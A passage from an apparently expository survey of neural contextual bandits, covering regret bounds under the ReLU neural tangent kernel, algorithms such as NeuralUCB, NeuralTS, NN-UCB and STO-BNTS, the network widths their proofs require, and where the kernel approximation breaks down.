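The adaptive bound is not sublinear in T for any d ≥ 2. With bounded rewards, regret is at most a constant times T, so for d ≥ 3 the adaptive bound is looser than this trivial bound once T is large enough.

The other bound is of order T^((2d−1)/(2d)), which is sublinear for every d. Dividing by T gives a bound on average regret that falls like T^(−1/(2d)). For d = 20, the regret exponent is 0.975, and halving the bound on average regret takes 2^40 times as many rounds. Over the first million rounds, the factor T^(−1/40) falls only from 1 to 0.71. If regret grew like √T, halving the average would take four times as many rounds.

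Average regret falls slowly because f is hard to learn, and giving up on reward wouldn't help much. Suppose a learner ignores rewards and always samples where σ is largest. After n rounds, its largest posterior variance is at most the average variance at the inputs it sampled, which is of order γ_n/n. Vakili and colleagues use this to prove that the prediction error at every input falls like n^(−1/(2d)) for the ReLU NTK, up to logarithms, which is the same rate as the average regret.

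### How the Sup construction gets independent samples

The Sup variant mentioned in the previous section reaches √(Tγ_T) for a fixed reward function. Kassraie and Krause adapt it from earlier work on linear and kernel bandits. It gives the learner about log T levels of precision. Each level has its own set of past rounds, empty at the start. In every round the learner begins at level 1 with all K options. At level i it computes μ and σ from that level's set alone and looks at the widths β_T σ(x) of the remaining options:

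- If every width is at most s/√T, it takes the option with the highest upper confidence bound and does not store the observation in any set.
- Otherwise, if every width is at most s/2^i, it drops the options whose upper bound is more than 2s/2^i below the highest one, and moves to level i + 1 with the rest.
- Otherwise it takes an option whose width exceeds s/2^i and adds the round to the set of level i.

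Whether a round enters the set at level i depends on the widths at that level and on which options the learner dropped at lower levels. The widths come from the posterior variance, which depends only on the inputs, and the dropped options depend on rewards in other sets. The rewards in the set at level i therefore do not affect which rounds enter it. Given the inputs, these rewards are independent, so a multiplier of order √(log T) is enough.

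With high probability, every option that survives to level i has a reward within 8s/2^i of the best. Each round stored at level i has σ_t(x_t) above s/(2^i β_T), so by the variance-sum argument there are at most about 4^i β_T² γ_T such rounds. If there are n_i of them, then 1/2^i is at most of order β_T √(γ_T/n_i), and their combined regret is at most about β_T √(γ_T n_i), which is no more than β_T √(γ_T T). There are log T levels. The rounds that the learner didn't store have widths of at most s/√T, and together they add at most a constant times √T to the regret. Total regret is therefore at most of order √(Tγ_T) up to logarithms, or T^((2d−1)/(2d)) for the ReLU NTK.

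Salgia and colleagues observe that Sup variants perform poorly in experiments because they explore too much. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, uses both upper and lower confidence bounds to decide when to explore.

Other methods reach the same rate when every round offers the same finite set of options. In *An Optimization-based Algorithm for Non-stationary Kernel Bandits without Prior Knowledge*, Hong, Li and Tewari (2022) have the learner draw its action from a probability distribution that trades off estimated loss against a log-determinant term rewarding informative choices. Because the learner knows the probabilities, it can correct for them when it estimates rewards, and it needs no confidence interval for adaptively collected data. With K options, the regret is of order √(γ_T T log K) up to logarithms, which is sublinear whenever γ_T is. They also prove a version for wide networks. However,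 γ_T is at most about (K/2) log T for a fixed set, so the NTK's slow eigenvalue decay matters only if K is large.

### Could a better algorithm do much better?

For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν on a D-dimensional cube, the best known regret is of order T^((ν+D)/(2ν+D)). Iwazaki describes this rate as optimal up to logarithmic factors that do not depend on the dimension, based on lower bounds that Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher proved in 2017. Setting ν = 1/2 and D = d − 1, the dimension of the sphere's surface, gives T^((2d−1)/(2d)), which is the Sup rate.

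The lower bound uses a family of reward functions that are nearly zero except for a bump of height 2ε, each at a different location. Checking one location for the bump takes about s²/ε² samples, and until the learner finds the bump it loses about 2ε per round. The kernel determines how narrow the bump can be. For ν = 1/2, a bump of height ε and width w has a norm of order ε/√w, so with B fixed, w can be as small as order ε². A surface of dimension d − 1 then fits about ε^(−2(d−1)) separate bumps, and the search takes about ε^(−2d) rounds. The loss over T rounds is largest when the search takes about T rounds, which makes ε of order T^(−1/(2d)) and the loss of order εT.

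The match has not yet been proved for the NTK on the sphere. Iwazaki explains that a packing argument extends the proof for the cube to other domains, but works it out on the sphere only for the squared-exponential kernel. The same steps should work for the Matérn kernel. The result would then transfer to the NTK with two or more hidden layers, because the two kernels have the same function space.

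The lower bound also assumes that the learner may pick any input in the domain in any round. Its hard family needs about T^((d−1)/d) locations, which is over 6,000 for d = 20 and T = 10,000. This construction doesn't show that regret must grow as fast for a contextual learner with ten options per round.

### Effective dimension

γ_T is a maximum over all possible inputs, and real contexts may be far less varied. The effective dimension measures the inputs that actually occur. Zhou and colleagues define it for NeuralUCB as

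d̃ = log det(I + H/s²)/log(1 + TK/s²),

where H is the NTK matrix on all TK contexts. The numerator is at most twice the maximum information gain of TK observations. Other authors, including Vakili and colleagues, use the trace of K_n(K_n + s²I)⁻¹, in which an eigenvalue λ counts as λ/(λ + s²), so that directions well above the noise count as one and those well below it as nearly zero. The two versions agree up to logarithms: since x/(1 + x) ≤ log(1 + x), the trace is at most log det(I + K_n/s²), which in turn is at most the trace times 1 + log(1 + λ_max/s²).

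Contexts in a low-dimensional subspace keep the effective dimension small. The NTK on unit vectors depends only on their inner product, so if all contexts lie in a subspace of dimension d_0, the kernel matrix is the same as for a network with d_0 inputs. The information gain then grows no faster than T^((d_0−1)/d_0), up to logarithms. With 20 features, 10,000 rounds and contexts in a three-dimensional subspace, this bound is about 460 instead of 6,300, ignoring constants and logarithms.

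If the contexts lie only near the subspace, the benefit is temporary. Under the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, moving an input by a small angle η changes its feature vector by a squared length of about 0.64η. If all contexts are within an angle η of the subspace, the information gain is therefore at most the subspace's own gain, calculated with half the noise variance, plus about 0.64Tη/s². For η = 0.001 and s² = 0.1, this extra term is about 64 after 10,000 rounds and 6,400 after a million. The term is proportional to η because the NTK has a cusp. For a kernel without one, it would be proportional to η² and much smaller.

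Kassraie and Krause turned handwritten digit classification into a bandit problem with ten actions and 7,840-dimensional inputs, so T^((d−1)/d) is practically T. The measured information gain grew only like T^0.45 over 10,000 rounds, and the regret grew like T^0.75 over 5,000. They point out that the images lie near a low-dimensional set. Putting the measured gain into √(Tγ_T) gives a regret exponent of 0.73, close to the measured 0.75, whereas γ_T√T gives 0.95. These exponents are rough because they come from fitted curves and the experiments kept only the diagonal of the gradient matrix.

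Many neural bandit guarantees still contain d̃. In *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, Sun, Wang and Xu (2025) prove a regret bound of order d̃^(3/2)√T, up to logarithms, for a method that trains several networks on randomly perturbed rewards and follows a randomly chosen one in each round. They assume a fixed set of K options, which keeps d̃ at roughly K or below. If the contexts spread over the sphere instead, d̃ grows like γ_T, and d̃^(3/2)√T exceeds T for every d ≥ 2.

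### When the bound grows linearly

Deb, Ban and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, prove that an adversary who fixes the contexts and the reward function before the first round can make the regret bounds of NeuralUCB and its Thompson-sampling counterpart, NeuralTS, grow at least linearly in T. The bounds depend on d̃ and on the rewards, and in such cases they no longer guarantee sublinear regret.

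NeuralUCB's bound is at least of order √(d̃T · hᵀH⁻¹h), so it grows linearly in T when hᵀH⁻¹h grows in proportion to T. Random rewards are enough to cause this. Suppose a fair coin sets each of the TK expected rewards in h to 0 or 1. The average of hᵀH⁻¹h over the coin flips is at least a quarter of the trace of H⁻¹, and that trace is at least TK/κ. So for any contexts, some choice of rewards gives hᵀH⁻¹h ≥ TK/(4κ). Since d̃ is at least 1 when κ ≥ 1, the bound is then at least of order T√(K/(4κ)). With ten options and κ = 2, that is 1.1T, which exceeds T, the largest regret possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

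These results concern only the regret bounds, and NeuralUCB's actual regret on the same contexts could be far smaller than linear. For the ReLU NTK on the sphere, evenly spread contexts give about T^((d−1)/d) eigenvalues above the noise level, so d̃ is not logarithmic in T. This contradicts a remark, which Deb and colleagues repeat from earlier papers, that d̃ is only logarithmic in T when the eigenvalues fall polynomially.

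Their alternative builds on SquareCB, Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm for turning any online regression method into a bandit algorithm, and does not use the posterior variance. The network predicts the loss of each of the K options. Let b be the option with the lowest predicted loss. The learner takes each other option with probability 1/(K + c · gap), where the gap is that option's predicted loss minus b's and c is a tuning constant. Otherwise it takes b. With K = 10 and c = 100, the learner takes an option with a gap of 0.1 with probability 5%, and one with a gap of 0.5 with probability 1.7%.

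The bandit regret is then of order √(KT·R), where R is the regret of the regression, meaning the squared error the network accumulates while learning minus that of the best weights in hindsight. The standard analysis gives R of order √T for wide networks, and hence a bandit regret of order √K T^(3/4). Deb and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the network's output, which gives the loss a unique minimum with at least quadratic growth around it. They prove that R is then logarithmic, so their algorithm NeuSquareCB has a bandit regret of order √(KT) up to logarithmic factors. Their second algorithm, NeuFastCB, uses a loss for probabilities and has a regret of order √(KL*) + K, where L* is the total loss of the best policy. This bound is much smaller than √(KT) when some policy is almost always right. Neither algorithm inverts a matrix, and neither bound contains d̃.

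Exploration depends only on predicted rewards. In the three-action example from the first section, where one action had 2 successes in 5 trials and another had 400 in 1,000, the rule would try both equally often, although more trials of the second would add almost no information.

A √(KT) regret bound also can't hold with the same constants for all bounded reward functions. If each round has two options, contexts never recur, and fair coin flips set each option's reward to 0 or 1 in advance, then past rewards don't help predict future ones. The better option in each round has an average reward of 3/4, while any learner averages 1/2, so every algorithm has an expected regret of T/4. The constants or assumptions of the new bounds must therefore reflect the difficulty that d̃ and hᵀH⁻¹h measure.

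### Smoother activations and convolutions

A learner can also reduce γ_T by choosing a network whose kernel has faster-falling eigenvalues. Vakili and colleagues study activations of the form max(0, z)^α, where α = 1 is the ReLU and larger values are smoother. The eigenvalue μ_ℓ falls like ℓ^(−(d+2α−2)), and the same head-and-tail argument gives γ_T of order T^((d−1)/(d+2α−2)) up to logarithms. Salgia and colleagues prove a regret of order T^((2d+2α−3)/(2d+4α−4)), which equals the Sup rate for the ReLU and approaches √T as α grows. For d = 20:

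| α | γ_T | Adaptive bound γ_T√T | Bound of Salgia and colleagues | More rounds needed to halve the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 0.95 | 1.45 | 0.975 | 1.1 trillion times |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 26,000 times |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.29 | 0.90 | 780 times |
| 11 | 0.475 | 0.975 | 0.74 | 14 times |

The adaptive bound becomes sublinear only when α exceeds d/2, which for 20 features means an activation of at least the eleventh power.

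Smoother activations give the better rate but need a stronger assumption about f. The norm bound ‖f‖ ≤ B requires f to have d/2 + α − 1 square-integrable derivatives, which for d = 20 means 10 for the ReLU (α = 1) and 20 for α = 11. The constants in the eigenvalue rates also grow exponentially with the number of layers when α > 1, but at most quadratically for the ReLU.

The same trade-off applies to methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain. In the wide limit, their kernel is the NNGP kernel, whose eigenvalues fall as fast as those of an NTK with α larger by one. With 20 features and ReLU units, γ_T is of order T^0.86 for the NNGP kernel, compared with T^0.95 for the NTK, but the reward function needs 11 derivatives instead of 10.

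A convolutional layer can also reduce γ_T, by removing functions that change when the input is cyclically shifted. Kassraie and Krause analyse a network with one convolutional layer that averages its output over all d cyclic shifts of the input. Its tangent kernel is the ordinary NTK averaged over shifts. This kernel has the same distinct eigenvalues as the NTK, but only about 1/d as many harmonics at each degree, because only the shift-invariant ones remain. The bound on γ_T falls by a factor of d^((d−1)/d), and the regret bound falls by the square root of that factor, which is about 4.1 when d = 20.

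The exponent of T stays the same, but at these rates a constant factor makes a large difference. Without convolution, a learner with 20 features would need 20^19 times as many rounds to lower the bound on its average regret by the same factor. The improvement holds only if the true reward function is unchanged by cyclic shifts, and Kassraie and Krause do not expect the result to carry over to deeper convolutional networks, which lose the exact invariance.

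## How are the guarantees carried over to a finite network?

The regret bounds in the last two sections concern exact kernel methods. A learner with a finite network uses the trained network's output in place of the posterior mean, and inner products of the network's gradients in place of the kernel. Regret theorems for neural bandits bound the resulting errors, but the bounds are small only for networks far wider than anyone could build.

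### NeuralUCB step by step

The NeuralUCB algorithm of Zhou and colleagues uses a ReLU network whose random initial weights θ_0 give an output of zero. The algorithm replaces each context x with (x, x)/√2 and splits each hidden layer into two halves. The halves start with identical weights, and each receives one copy of the context. The output layer gives them opposite signs, so their contributions cancel. Unlike an output layer of zeros, this initialisation keeps the full tangent kernel.

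The learner starts with the matrix Z = s²I. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output at the current weights, in the scaling where the empirical kernel is g(x)ᵀg(x′)/m. In round t the learner does the following:

1. It gives each option x the score f_θ(x) + β_t σ_t(x), where θ is the current weight vector and σ_t²(x) = s² g(x)ᵀZ⁻¹g(x)/m.
2. It takes the option with the highest score and observes the reward.
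3. It adds g(x_t)g(x_t)ᵀ/m to Z.
4. It returns to the initial weights θ_0 and runs gradient descent on ½ Σ_i (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)² + ½ m s²‖θ − θ_0‖², using all rewards so far.
5. It recalculates β_t.

Zhou and colleagues leave the factor s² out of σ_t² and use a multiplier s times as large, which gives the same score. Their regret theorem requires s² ≥ 1.

Retraining takes a lot of computation because the theorem requires on the order of TL/s² gradient steps per round, times a logarithmic factor. With T = 10,000, L = 2, s² = 1 and all constants equal to 1, this is about 580,000 steps per round, regardless of the network's width.

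The learner computes each gradient at that round's weights, adds it to Z, and never recalculates it. After 1,000 rounds Z contains gradients from 1,000 different weight vectors, so σ_t is not the posterior standard deviation of any single Gaussian process. Kassraie and Krause describe this as using a prior that changes with t.

### Frozen gradients and random draws

Kassraie and Krause's own algorithm, NN-UCB, takes every gradient at the initial weights. The trained network still supplies the prediction, but σ_t is now, up to the same factor s, exactly the posterior standard deviation for one fixed kernel, the empirical NTK at θ_0. Zhou and colleagues' simpler variant, NeuralUCB_0, never trains the network and predicts by ridge regression on the initial gradients, so it is an ordinary linear bandit algorithm with one feature per weight.

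*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces the upper confidence bound with a random draw. For each option, its algorithm, NeuralTS, draws a value from a normal distribution whose mean is the network's prediction and whose standard deviation is a widened σ_t. It then chooses the option with the highest value. This takes only K random numbers per round, one per option, whereas sampling the network's weights would take one per weight.

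NeuralTS draws a separate value for each option, whereas the Thompson sampling of the first section draws a single reward function for all of them. If ten options have identical contexts, a single reward function gives them all the same value, but NeuralTS draws ten different values, the largest of which lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. NeuralTS therefore explores more than Thompson sampling when many options are alike.

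| Algorithm | Prediction | Gradients in σ_t | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | Trained network | At the weights of each round | Highest upper bound |
| NeuralUCB_0 | Ridge regression on initial gradients | At the initial weights | Highest upper bound |
| NN-UCB | Trained network | At the initial weights | Highest upper bound |
| NeuralTS | Trained network | At the weights of each round | Highest random draw |

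The theorem in the NN-UCB paper covers the Sup variant from the previous section. The theorems for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS apply to the algorithms themselves, but give bounds of the form d̃√T, where d̃ is the effective dimension.

### From kernel regression to a trained network

The proof for NeuralUCB begins by writing the expected rewards as a linear function of the initial gradients. Let g_0(x) be the gradient at θ_0. Zhou and colleagues look for weights θ* such that

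g_0(x)ᵀ(θ* − θ_0) = f(x)

at each of the TK contexts. This is a system of TK linear equations with one unknown per weight. Let G be the matrix with one row g_0(x)ᵀ/√m per context, so that GGᵀ is the empirical kernel matrix. If GGᵀ has an inverse, the solution closest to θ_0 satisfies √m‖θ* − θ_0‖ = √(hᵀ(GGᵀ)⁻¹h), where h is the vector of expected rewards. In a wide network GGᵀ is close to the NTK matrix H. If the two differ by at most half of H's smallest eigenvalue λ_0, the length is at most √(2hᵀH⁻¹h), which is where the factor 2 in the norm parameter S comes from.

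This step is exact, so it adds no error to the regret, but it requires a width of order T⁴K⁴L⁶/λ_0⁴. The weights θ* are used only in the proof, and a network with these weights need not output the true rewards.

Next, the proof shows that training keeps the weights near θ_0. The initial output is zero, so the loss starts at half the sum of the squared rewards, which is at most t/2 if every reward is at most 1 in absolute value. Gradient descent on the linearised network never raises the loss, so the penalty never exceeds t/2, and the weights stay within √(t/(ms²)) of θ_0. Zhou and colleagues prove that the weights of the real network stay within twice this distance.

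At practical widths this bound allows a lot of movement. A network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, initialised as above, has a weight vector of length about 6.5. After 1,000 rounds with s² = 1, the bound on the movement is 6.3, almost as large as the initial length.

As the weights move, some ReLU units switch on or off, which changes the gradient. A move of length r changes it by a relative amount of order r^(1/3). Since r is of order √(t/m), the change is of order (t/m)^(1/6). Halving an error of order m^(−1/6) takes 64 times the width, compared with four times for an error of order m^(−1/2). This slow rate is the main reason the widths below are so large. Because the gradients barely change, the trained weights end up close to the ridge regression solution on the initial gradients. The remaining distance comes partly from stopping gradient descent early and partly from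 the network's nonlinearity, which contributes a term of order m^(−1/6) in the relevant scale.

For ridge regression on fixed gradients, the confidence bound for adaptively chosen inputs applies directly, so with high probability θ* lies in an ellipsoid around the ridge solution in every round. NeuralUCB instead centres its ellipsoid on the trained weights and shapes it with gradients from many weight vectors, so the proof enlarges the ellipsoid until it contains θ* despite both changes. The usual UCB argument then bounds the loss in round t by 2β_t σ_t(x_t), plus a linearisation error whose main part is of order t^(2/3) L³ √(log m)/m^(1/6).

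The last step is to bound log det Z without a term that grows with the width. Z has one row per weight, but det(I + GᵀG/s²) equals det(I + GGᵀ/s²), and the second matrix has one row per context at any width. Including the contexts the learner did not choose can only raise the determinant. If m is of order T⁶K⁶L⁶, replacing GGᵀ with H adds at most 1 to the log determinant. Ignoring the change in the gradients, log det(Z/s²) is therefore at most d̃ log(1 + TK/s²) + 1.

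### What the errors do to the multiplier

With s² = 1, the multiplier that NeuralUCB calculates has the form

β_t = E_1 [S + ν√(log det Z + E_2 + 2 log(1/δ))] + E_3.

For an infinitely wide, fully trained network, E_1 = 1 and E_2 = E_3 = 0. The formula then becomes the adaptive multiplier from the section on confidence bounds, with S in place of B and the learner's own log-determinant in place of 2γ_t. At finite width, writing q for √(log m)/m^(1/6) and C for constants that the theorem leaves unspecified, the corrections are

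E_1 = √(1 + C q L⁴ t^(7/6))

E_2 = C q L⁴ t^(5/3)

E_3 = (1 + C t L) q L^(7/2) t^(5/3) (1 + √t), plus a term for incomplete training.

For m = 1,024, L = 3, t = 1,000 and C = 1, the value of q is 0.83 and the product inside E_1 is 0.83 × 81 × 3,162, or about 212,000.

| Correction | Cause | Value |
|---|---|---|
| E_1 | The gradients in Z come from changing weights | 460 |
| E_2 | The same change, in the log-determinant | 6.7 million |
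| E_3 | The trained network differs from ridge regression | 3.8 × 10¹¹ |

Since E_1 multiplies the whole bracket, the confidence interval would be 460 times as wide as in the infinite-width theory even without the other two corrections. Reducing E_1 to 1.1 would require about 10⁴² units per layer. With rewards between 0 and 1, an interval of width 10¹¹ σ_t contains no information, and a learner that used this β_t would in effect choose by σ_t alone. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues use a constant multiplier chosen by grid search.

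These figures are upper limits on the error, calculated with an assumed constant, so they do not show that a network of width 1,024 needs intervals this wide. Part of the excess comes from looseness in the proof. For example, the proof bounds E_3 with the largest eigenvalue of Z where its square root would be enough, which adds a factor of about 55 here.

Freezing the gradients, as in NN-UCB, removes E_1 and E_2, because every gradient in Z is then taken at θ_0. The gap between the trained network and ridge regression remains. It adds a term of order L³ (TB/(ms²))^(5/3) √(m³ log m) to Kassraie and Krause's fixed-width regret bound, which shrinks like m^(−1/6) up to a logarithmic factor. With m = 1,024, L = 3, T = 1,000, B = 1 and s² = 1, the term is about 2.2 million. It falls below 1,000, an average regret of 1 per round, only when m reaches about 10²⁶.

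For NeuralTS, Zhang and colleagues collect all the width errors in one quantity, ε(m), and add it to the confidence interval. The draw for the best option, plus ε(m), exceeds that option's true reward with probability at least 1/(4e√π), or about 5%, which is enough to keep the learner trying that option. The bound on the loss in each round then includes 4ε(m), so the bound on total regret includes 4Tε(m). The factor that widens the draws also contains the effective dimension of all TK contexts, which the learner cannot calculate because it has not yet seen the later ones. NeuralUCB avoids this problem by using the determinant of its own matrix Z.

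### The smallest eigenvalue

All these theorems assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on the contexts is at least some λ_0 > 0. Zhou and colleagues call this assumption mild and note that it holds as long as no two contexts are parallel, which for unit vectors means that no two are identical or opposite.

If the same context appears twice, H has two identical rows and its smallest eigenvalue is zero. The theorem therefore does not cover a learner that chooses among the same K options in every round, even though this is the easiest case by the measure of the previous section, because the information gain grows only logarithmically. The proof could easily be repaired by defining λ_0 on the distinct contexts only, since identical contexts give identical equations for θ*.

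Near-duplicates are harder to deal with. The smallest eigenvalue of H, λ_0, is at most the smallest eigenvalue of the two-by-two block for any pair of inputs x and x′. If the two inputs have the same prior variance, the block's smallest eigenvalue is k(x, x) − k(x, x′). For two contexts one degree apart, this difference is 0.0059 under the ReLU kernel, as computed earlier. The width requirement contains 1/λ_0⁴, which is then at least 8 × 10⁸.

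With many contexts, some pairs will be much closer. Suppose a problem with ten options and 10,000 rounds has 100,000 contexts spread uniformly at random over the unit sphere in three dimensions. The closest pair is typically about 0.002 degrees apart, so λ_0 is at most about 10⁻⁵ and 1/λ_0⁴ is at least about 10²⁰. Multiplying by T⁴K⁴L⁶ with L = 2 gives a width of about 10⁴². Because the smallest distance shrinks like 1/(TK) in three dimensions, the required width grows at least like T⁸K⁸. In higher dimensions random contexts lie further apart, and the closest pair matters less.

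Kassraie and Krause call their version of the assumption "sufficient exploration" because it holds when the learner never chooses the same input twice. But a successful learner tends to keep choosing inputs similar to its best ones.

### How wide is wide enough?

The theorems of Zhou and colleagues, Kassraie and Krause, and Zhang and colleagues require m to be at least polynomial in T, K, L, 1/λ_0 and a few other quantities, without specifying the polynomial. For NeuralUCB, it can be estimated from the lemmas and the error terms. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses T = 10,000, K = 10, L = 2 and s² = 1.

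| Width of order | Purpose | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T⁴K⁴L⁶/λ_0⁴ | Rewards are linear in the initial gradients | 6 × 10²¹/λ_0⁴ |
| T⁶K⁶L⁶ | The log-determinant is close to the NTK's | 6 × 10³¹ |
| T⁷L²¹ | The trained weights stay near their start | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| T¹⁰L¹⁸ | The linearisation errors of all rounds add up to less than 1 | 3 × 10⁴⁵ |
| T¹⁹L²⁷ | The correction E_3 is below 1 | 10⁸⁴ |

The third row comes from a lemma but leaves out the (log m)³ in its condition, which raises the width to about 10⁴⁰. The corresponding condition in the appendix has another factor of order √T inside the sixth power, so T⁷ becomes T¹⁰. For NeuralTS, Zhang and colleagues give an explicit condition whose largest term is of order T¹³L²⁴, or about 10⁵⁹ in this example.

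In contrast, Zhou and colleagues use networks with 20 or 100 hidden units in their experiments, and they note that their width bound is probably not tight. Zhang and colleagues report good performance with m = 100 and attribute the discrepancy to the limits of current NTK theory. Some minimum width is still necessary, because the equations for θ* have a solution for every possible reward vector only if the network has at least as many weights as there are distinct contexts. A network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer has 21 weights per hidden unit, so it needs at least about 4,800 units for 100,000 contexts. This is far below the 10³⁴ units in the existing proofs, which therefore establish little about networks of practical size.

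The required width depends on the number of rounds T, so T must also be known in advance. If it is not, Zhang and colleagues suggest restarting with a wider network whenever the number of rounds doubles. This preserves the order of the regret bound, but the learner discards its data at every restart.

### Smooth activations

The rate m^(−1/6) comes from ReLU units that switch on and off, and smoother activations improve it. For activations max(0, z)^α with α ≥ 2, and with s² = 1, the confidence interval of Salgia and colleagues has extra terms of order t/m in the half-width and √(t³/m) in the multiplier. With constants of 1, the multiplier term is about 990 at t = 1,000 and m = 1,024. It falls to 1 at a width of 10⁹, or 10¹² for 10,000 rounds. These widths are still impractical, but they are more than 20 orders of magnitude below the NeuralUCB figures.

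The kernel approximation also improves. In the ReLU result that Zhou and colleagues use, approximating each entry of the NTK matrix to within an error e takes a width of order 1/e⁴. The lemma of Salgia and colleagues reduces this to order 1/e², though with a factor that grows exponentially with depth. At this rate, the condition for linear rewards would drop from (TK/λ_0)⁴ to (TK/λ_0)². But a smooth kernel has no cusp, so two nearby contexts give a much smaller λ_0 than under the ReLU kernel, which cancels part of the improvement. The theorem still requires a width polynomial in T, K and 1/λ_0.

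Salgia and colleagues prove their regret theorem for NeuralGCB, an algorithm that sorts past rounds into about log₂ T levels of uncertainty and keeps one network for each level, or 14 networks for 10,000 rounds. When the options at some level are still too uncertain, NeuralGCB first chooses the option with the best prediction at the previous level for a fixed number of rounds, and only then explores.

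NeuralGCB also retrains a network only after a batch of new observations has arrived at its level. This adds at most the largest batch size times γ_T to the regret bound. For d = 10 and T = 10,000, γ_T is about 4,000 ignoring constants, so batches of ten would add about 40,000 to the bound, although the regret itself cannot exceed 10,000.

### Thompson sampling by training

The theorems for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS assume the full matrix Z, whereas practical versions keep only its diagonal. Dai, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Then-Optimize Batch Neural Thompson Sampling*, avoid the matrix altogether. They study the search for the best input in a fixed finite set, where the learner tests several inputs at once. For each test, their algorithm STO-BNTS does the following:

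1. It draws new initial weights θ_0 and adds a fixed random function to the network, so that the initial function has the full NTK as its covariance. This is the construction of He and colleagues from the section on ensembles.
2. It trains the network on all data so far, with a penalty on the distance from θ_0.
3. It tests the input where the trained network's output is highest.

Each trained network serves as one draw of the reward function, so the learner never computes σ_t. Separate draws also make the tests in a batch differ.

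The published pseudocode uses the observed rewards as training targets, without the fresh noise that He and colleagues add. This makes the variance across networks too small, especially at inputs the learner has already tried. For example, with prior variance 2, noise variance 0.1 and one observation at x, the posterior variance at x is 0.095, but the variance across networks is only 0.0045.

Dai and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √(Tγ_T), up to logarithms, for infinitely wide networks and a reward function drawn from the NTK-GP. The bound also contains a factor e^c, where c limits how much the tests in one batch can reveal about the function. To keep c at 1, the learner must start with about (b − 1)^d rounds of pure exploration, where b is the batch size and d is the number of features. They treat this number as a constant because it does not depend on T, but with batches of five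 and 20 features it is 4²⁰, or about 10¹².

Dai and colleagues have a guarantee for finite networks only for a second version, STO-BNTS-Linear, which trains a linear model on the initial gradients of a random network. Its draws follow a Gaussian process with the empirical NTK at any width, so the approximation error comes only from the difference between the empirical kernel and its limit. The regret bound stays sublinear if the network is wide enough. They still expect the fully trained version to work better, because it can use more of the network's capacity than a linear model on the initial gradients can.

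### Ensembles and unequal noise

The ensemble sampling method of Sun and colleagues, which acts on the predictions of one network chosen at random from several, also avoids Z. Unlike STO-BNTS, it does not need to train a new network from scratch for every decision. Its regret bound is larger than NeuralUCB's by a factor of √d̃. The bound depends on the NTK's effective dimension, so it still requires the network to stay close to its kernel limit.

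NeuralUCB treats all observations as equally noisy, but a click with probability 0.01 has a noise variance of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a click with probability 0.5. Variance-aware versions divide each squared error, and each gradient product in Z, by an estimate of that round's noise variance or an upper bound on it. Precise observations then reduce σ_t more, and the learner explores less when the noise is low.

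This weighting makes the width condition harder to meet. If every observation has a weight of 100, the initial loss is 100 times as large, and the bound on how far the network's parameters move is the same as it would be after 100 times as many rounds. A required width of order T⁷ then grows by a factor of 10¹⁴.

### A guarantee without a width condition

All of these versions still require a very wide network, although smooth activations reduce the width needed and frozen gradients simplify the condition. A learner can avoid this condition by not training the network. NeuralUCB_0 and STO-BNTS-Linear use fixed gradient features, so they are exact kernel methods for the empirical NTK of the initial network. The confidence bounds for kernel regression then hold at any width if the reward function has a small norm under this empirical kernel.

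For a narrow network, this is a strong assumption about the rewards. With 20 inputs and 100 hidden units, the reward must be exactly or nearly a linear combination of 2,100 fixed random features. The guarantee also does not cover the trained network's predictions, which Zhou and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both expect to be better than those of the fixed features.

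## Where does the kernel approximation break down?

The proofs in the previous section guarantee that a network's gradients barely change during training, but only if the network is too wide to build. Experiments and scaling arguments show that the gradients often change in practice, and for some reward functions a learner does better when they change.

### Too little width for the depth and the data

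Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, measured how much the gradients change when the weights move. As before, J is the matrix of gradients at the training inputs. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical kernel matrix JJᵀ. A network exactly linear in its weights could fit the data by moving them at most ‖y − u_0‖/√λ_min. Their criterion, from a theorem about a fast training method, natural gradient descent, is that J changes by at most √λ_min/6 anywhere within three times this distance of the initial weights.

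Wenger and colleagues drew random weight vectors at that distance and measured how much the gradients changed. They began with a case that favours the theory, a network with one hidden ReLU layer and 16 two-dimensional inputs, in which only the input weights train. The gradients changed by more than the limit at every width tested, up to 10 million units. In theory the change shrinks only like m^(−1/6) as the width m grows. Networks with three and five layers also exceeded the limit, and the deeper one was further from linear. A ten-layer convolutional network trained on 400 photographs exceeded it by many orders of magnitude, and the excess grew when photographs were added.

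More data can make the criterion harder to meet, because nearby inputs, which a bandit learner keeps collecting, make λ_min small. A smaller λ_min tightens the limit on the gradient change and lengthens the distance over which that limit must hold. Under the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel, the limit is 17 times tighter for two inputs one degree apart than for two perpendicular ones, and the distance is 17 times as long for the same ‖y − u_0‖.

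The criterion guarantees fast training, but a network can make kernel-like predictions without meeting it. Real training may also move the weights less than the test did, or in less harmful directions, so it is useful to compare trained networks directly with the infinite-width limit. Wenger and colleagues did this for a three-layer network with 128 units per layer, a common choice for regression, and found that its predictions and error bars differed greatly from those of the limit. Making the network ten times wider did not reduce these differences much.

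Current proofs still require the network to stay close to its kernel approximation. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (November 2026) explicitly assumes this, and its exploration multiplier includes a width-dependent error multiplied by 2√t.

### Scaling and learning rate

Width alone does not make a network behave like a kernel method. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace lazy training to the scale of the network's output. They compare two effects of one small gradient step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the gradients. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially while the gradients hardly change. For squared error, this happens when

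‖f_0 − y‖ · ‖∇²f_0‖ / ‖∇f_0‖² is much smaller than 1,

where ∇²f_0 contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Now multiply the network's output by a constant α, and suppose that the initial output is zero. The second derivatives grow by a factor α and the squared gradients by α², so the ratio falls like 1/α. Even a ten-unit network becomes lazy if α is large enough.

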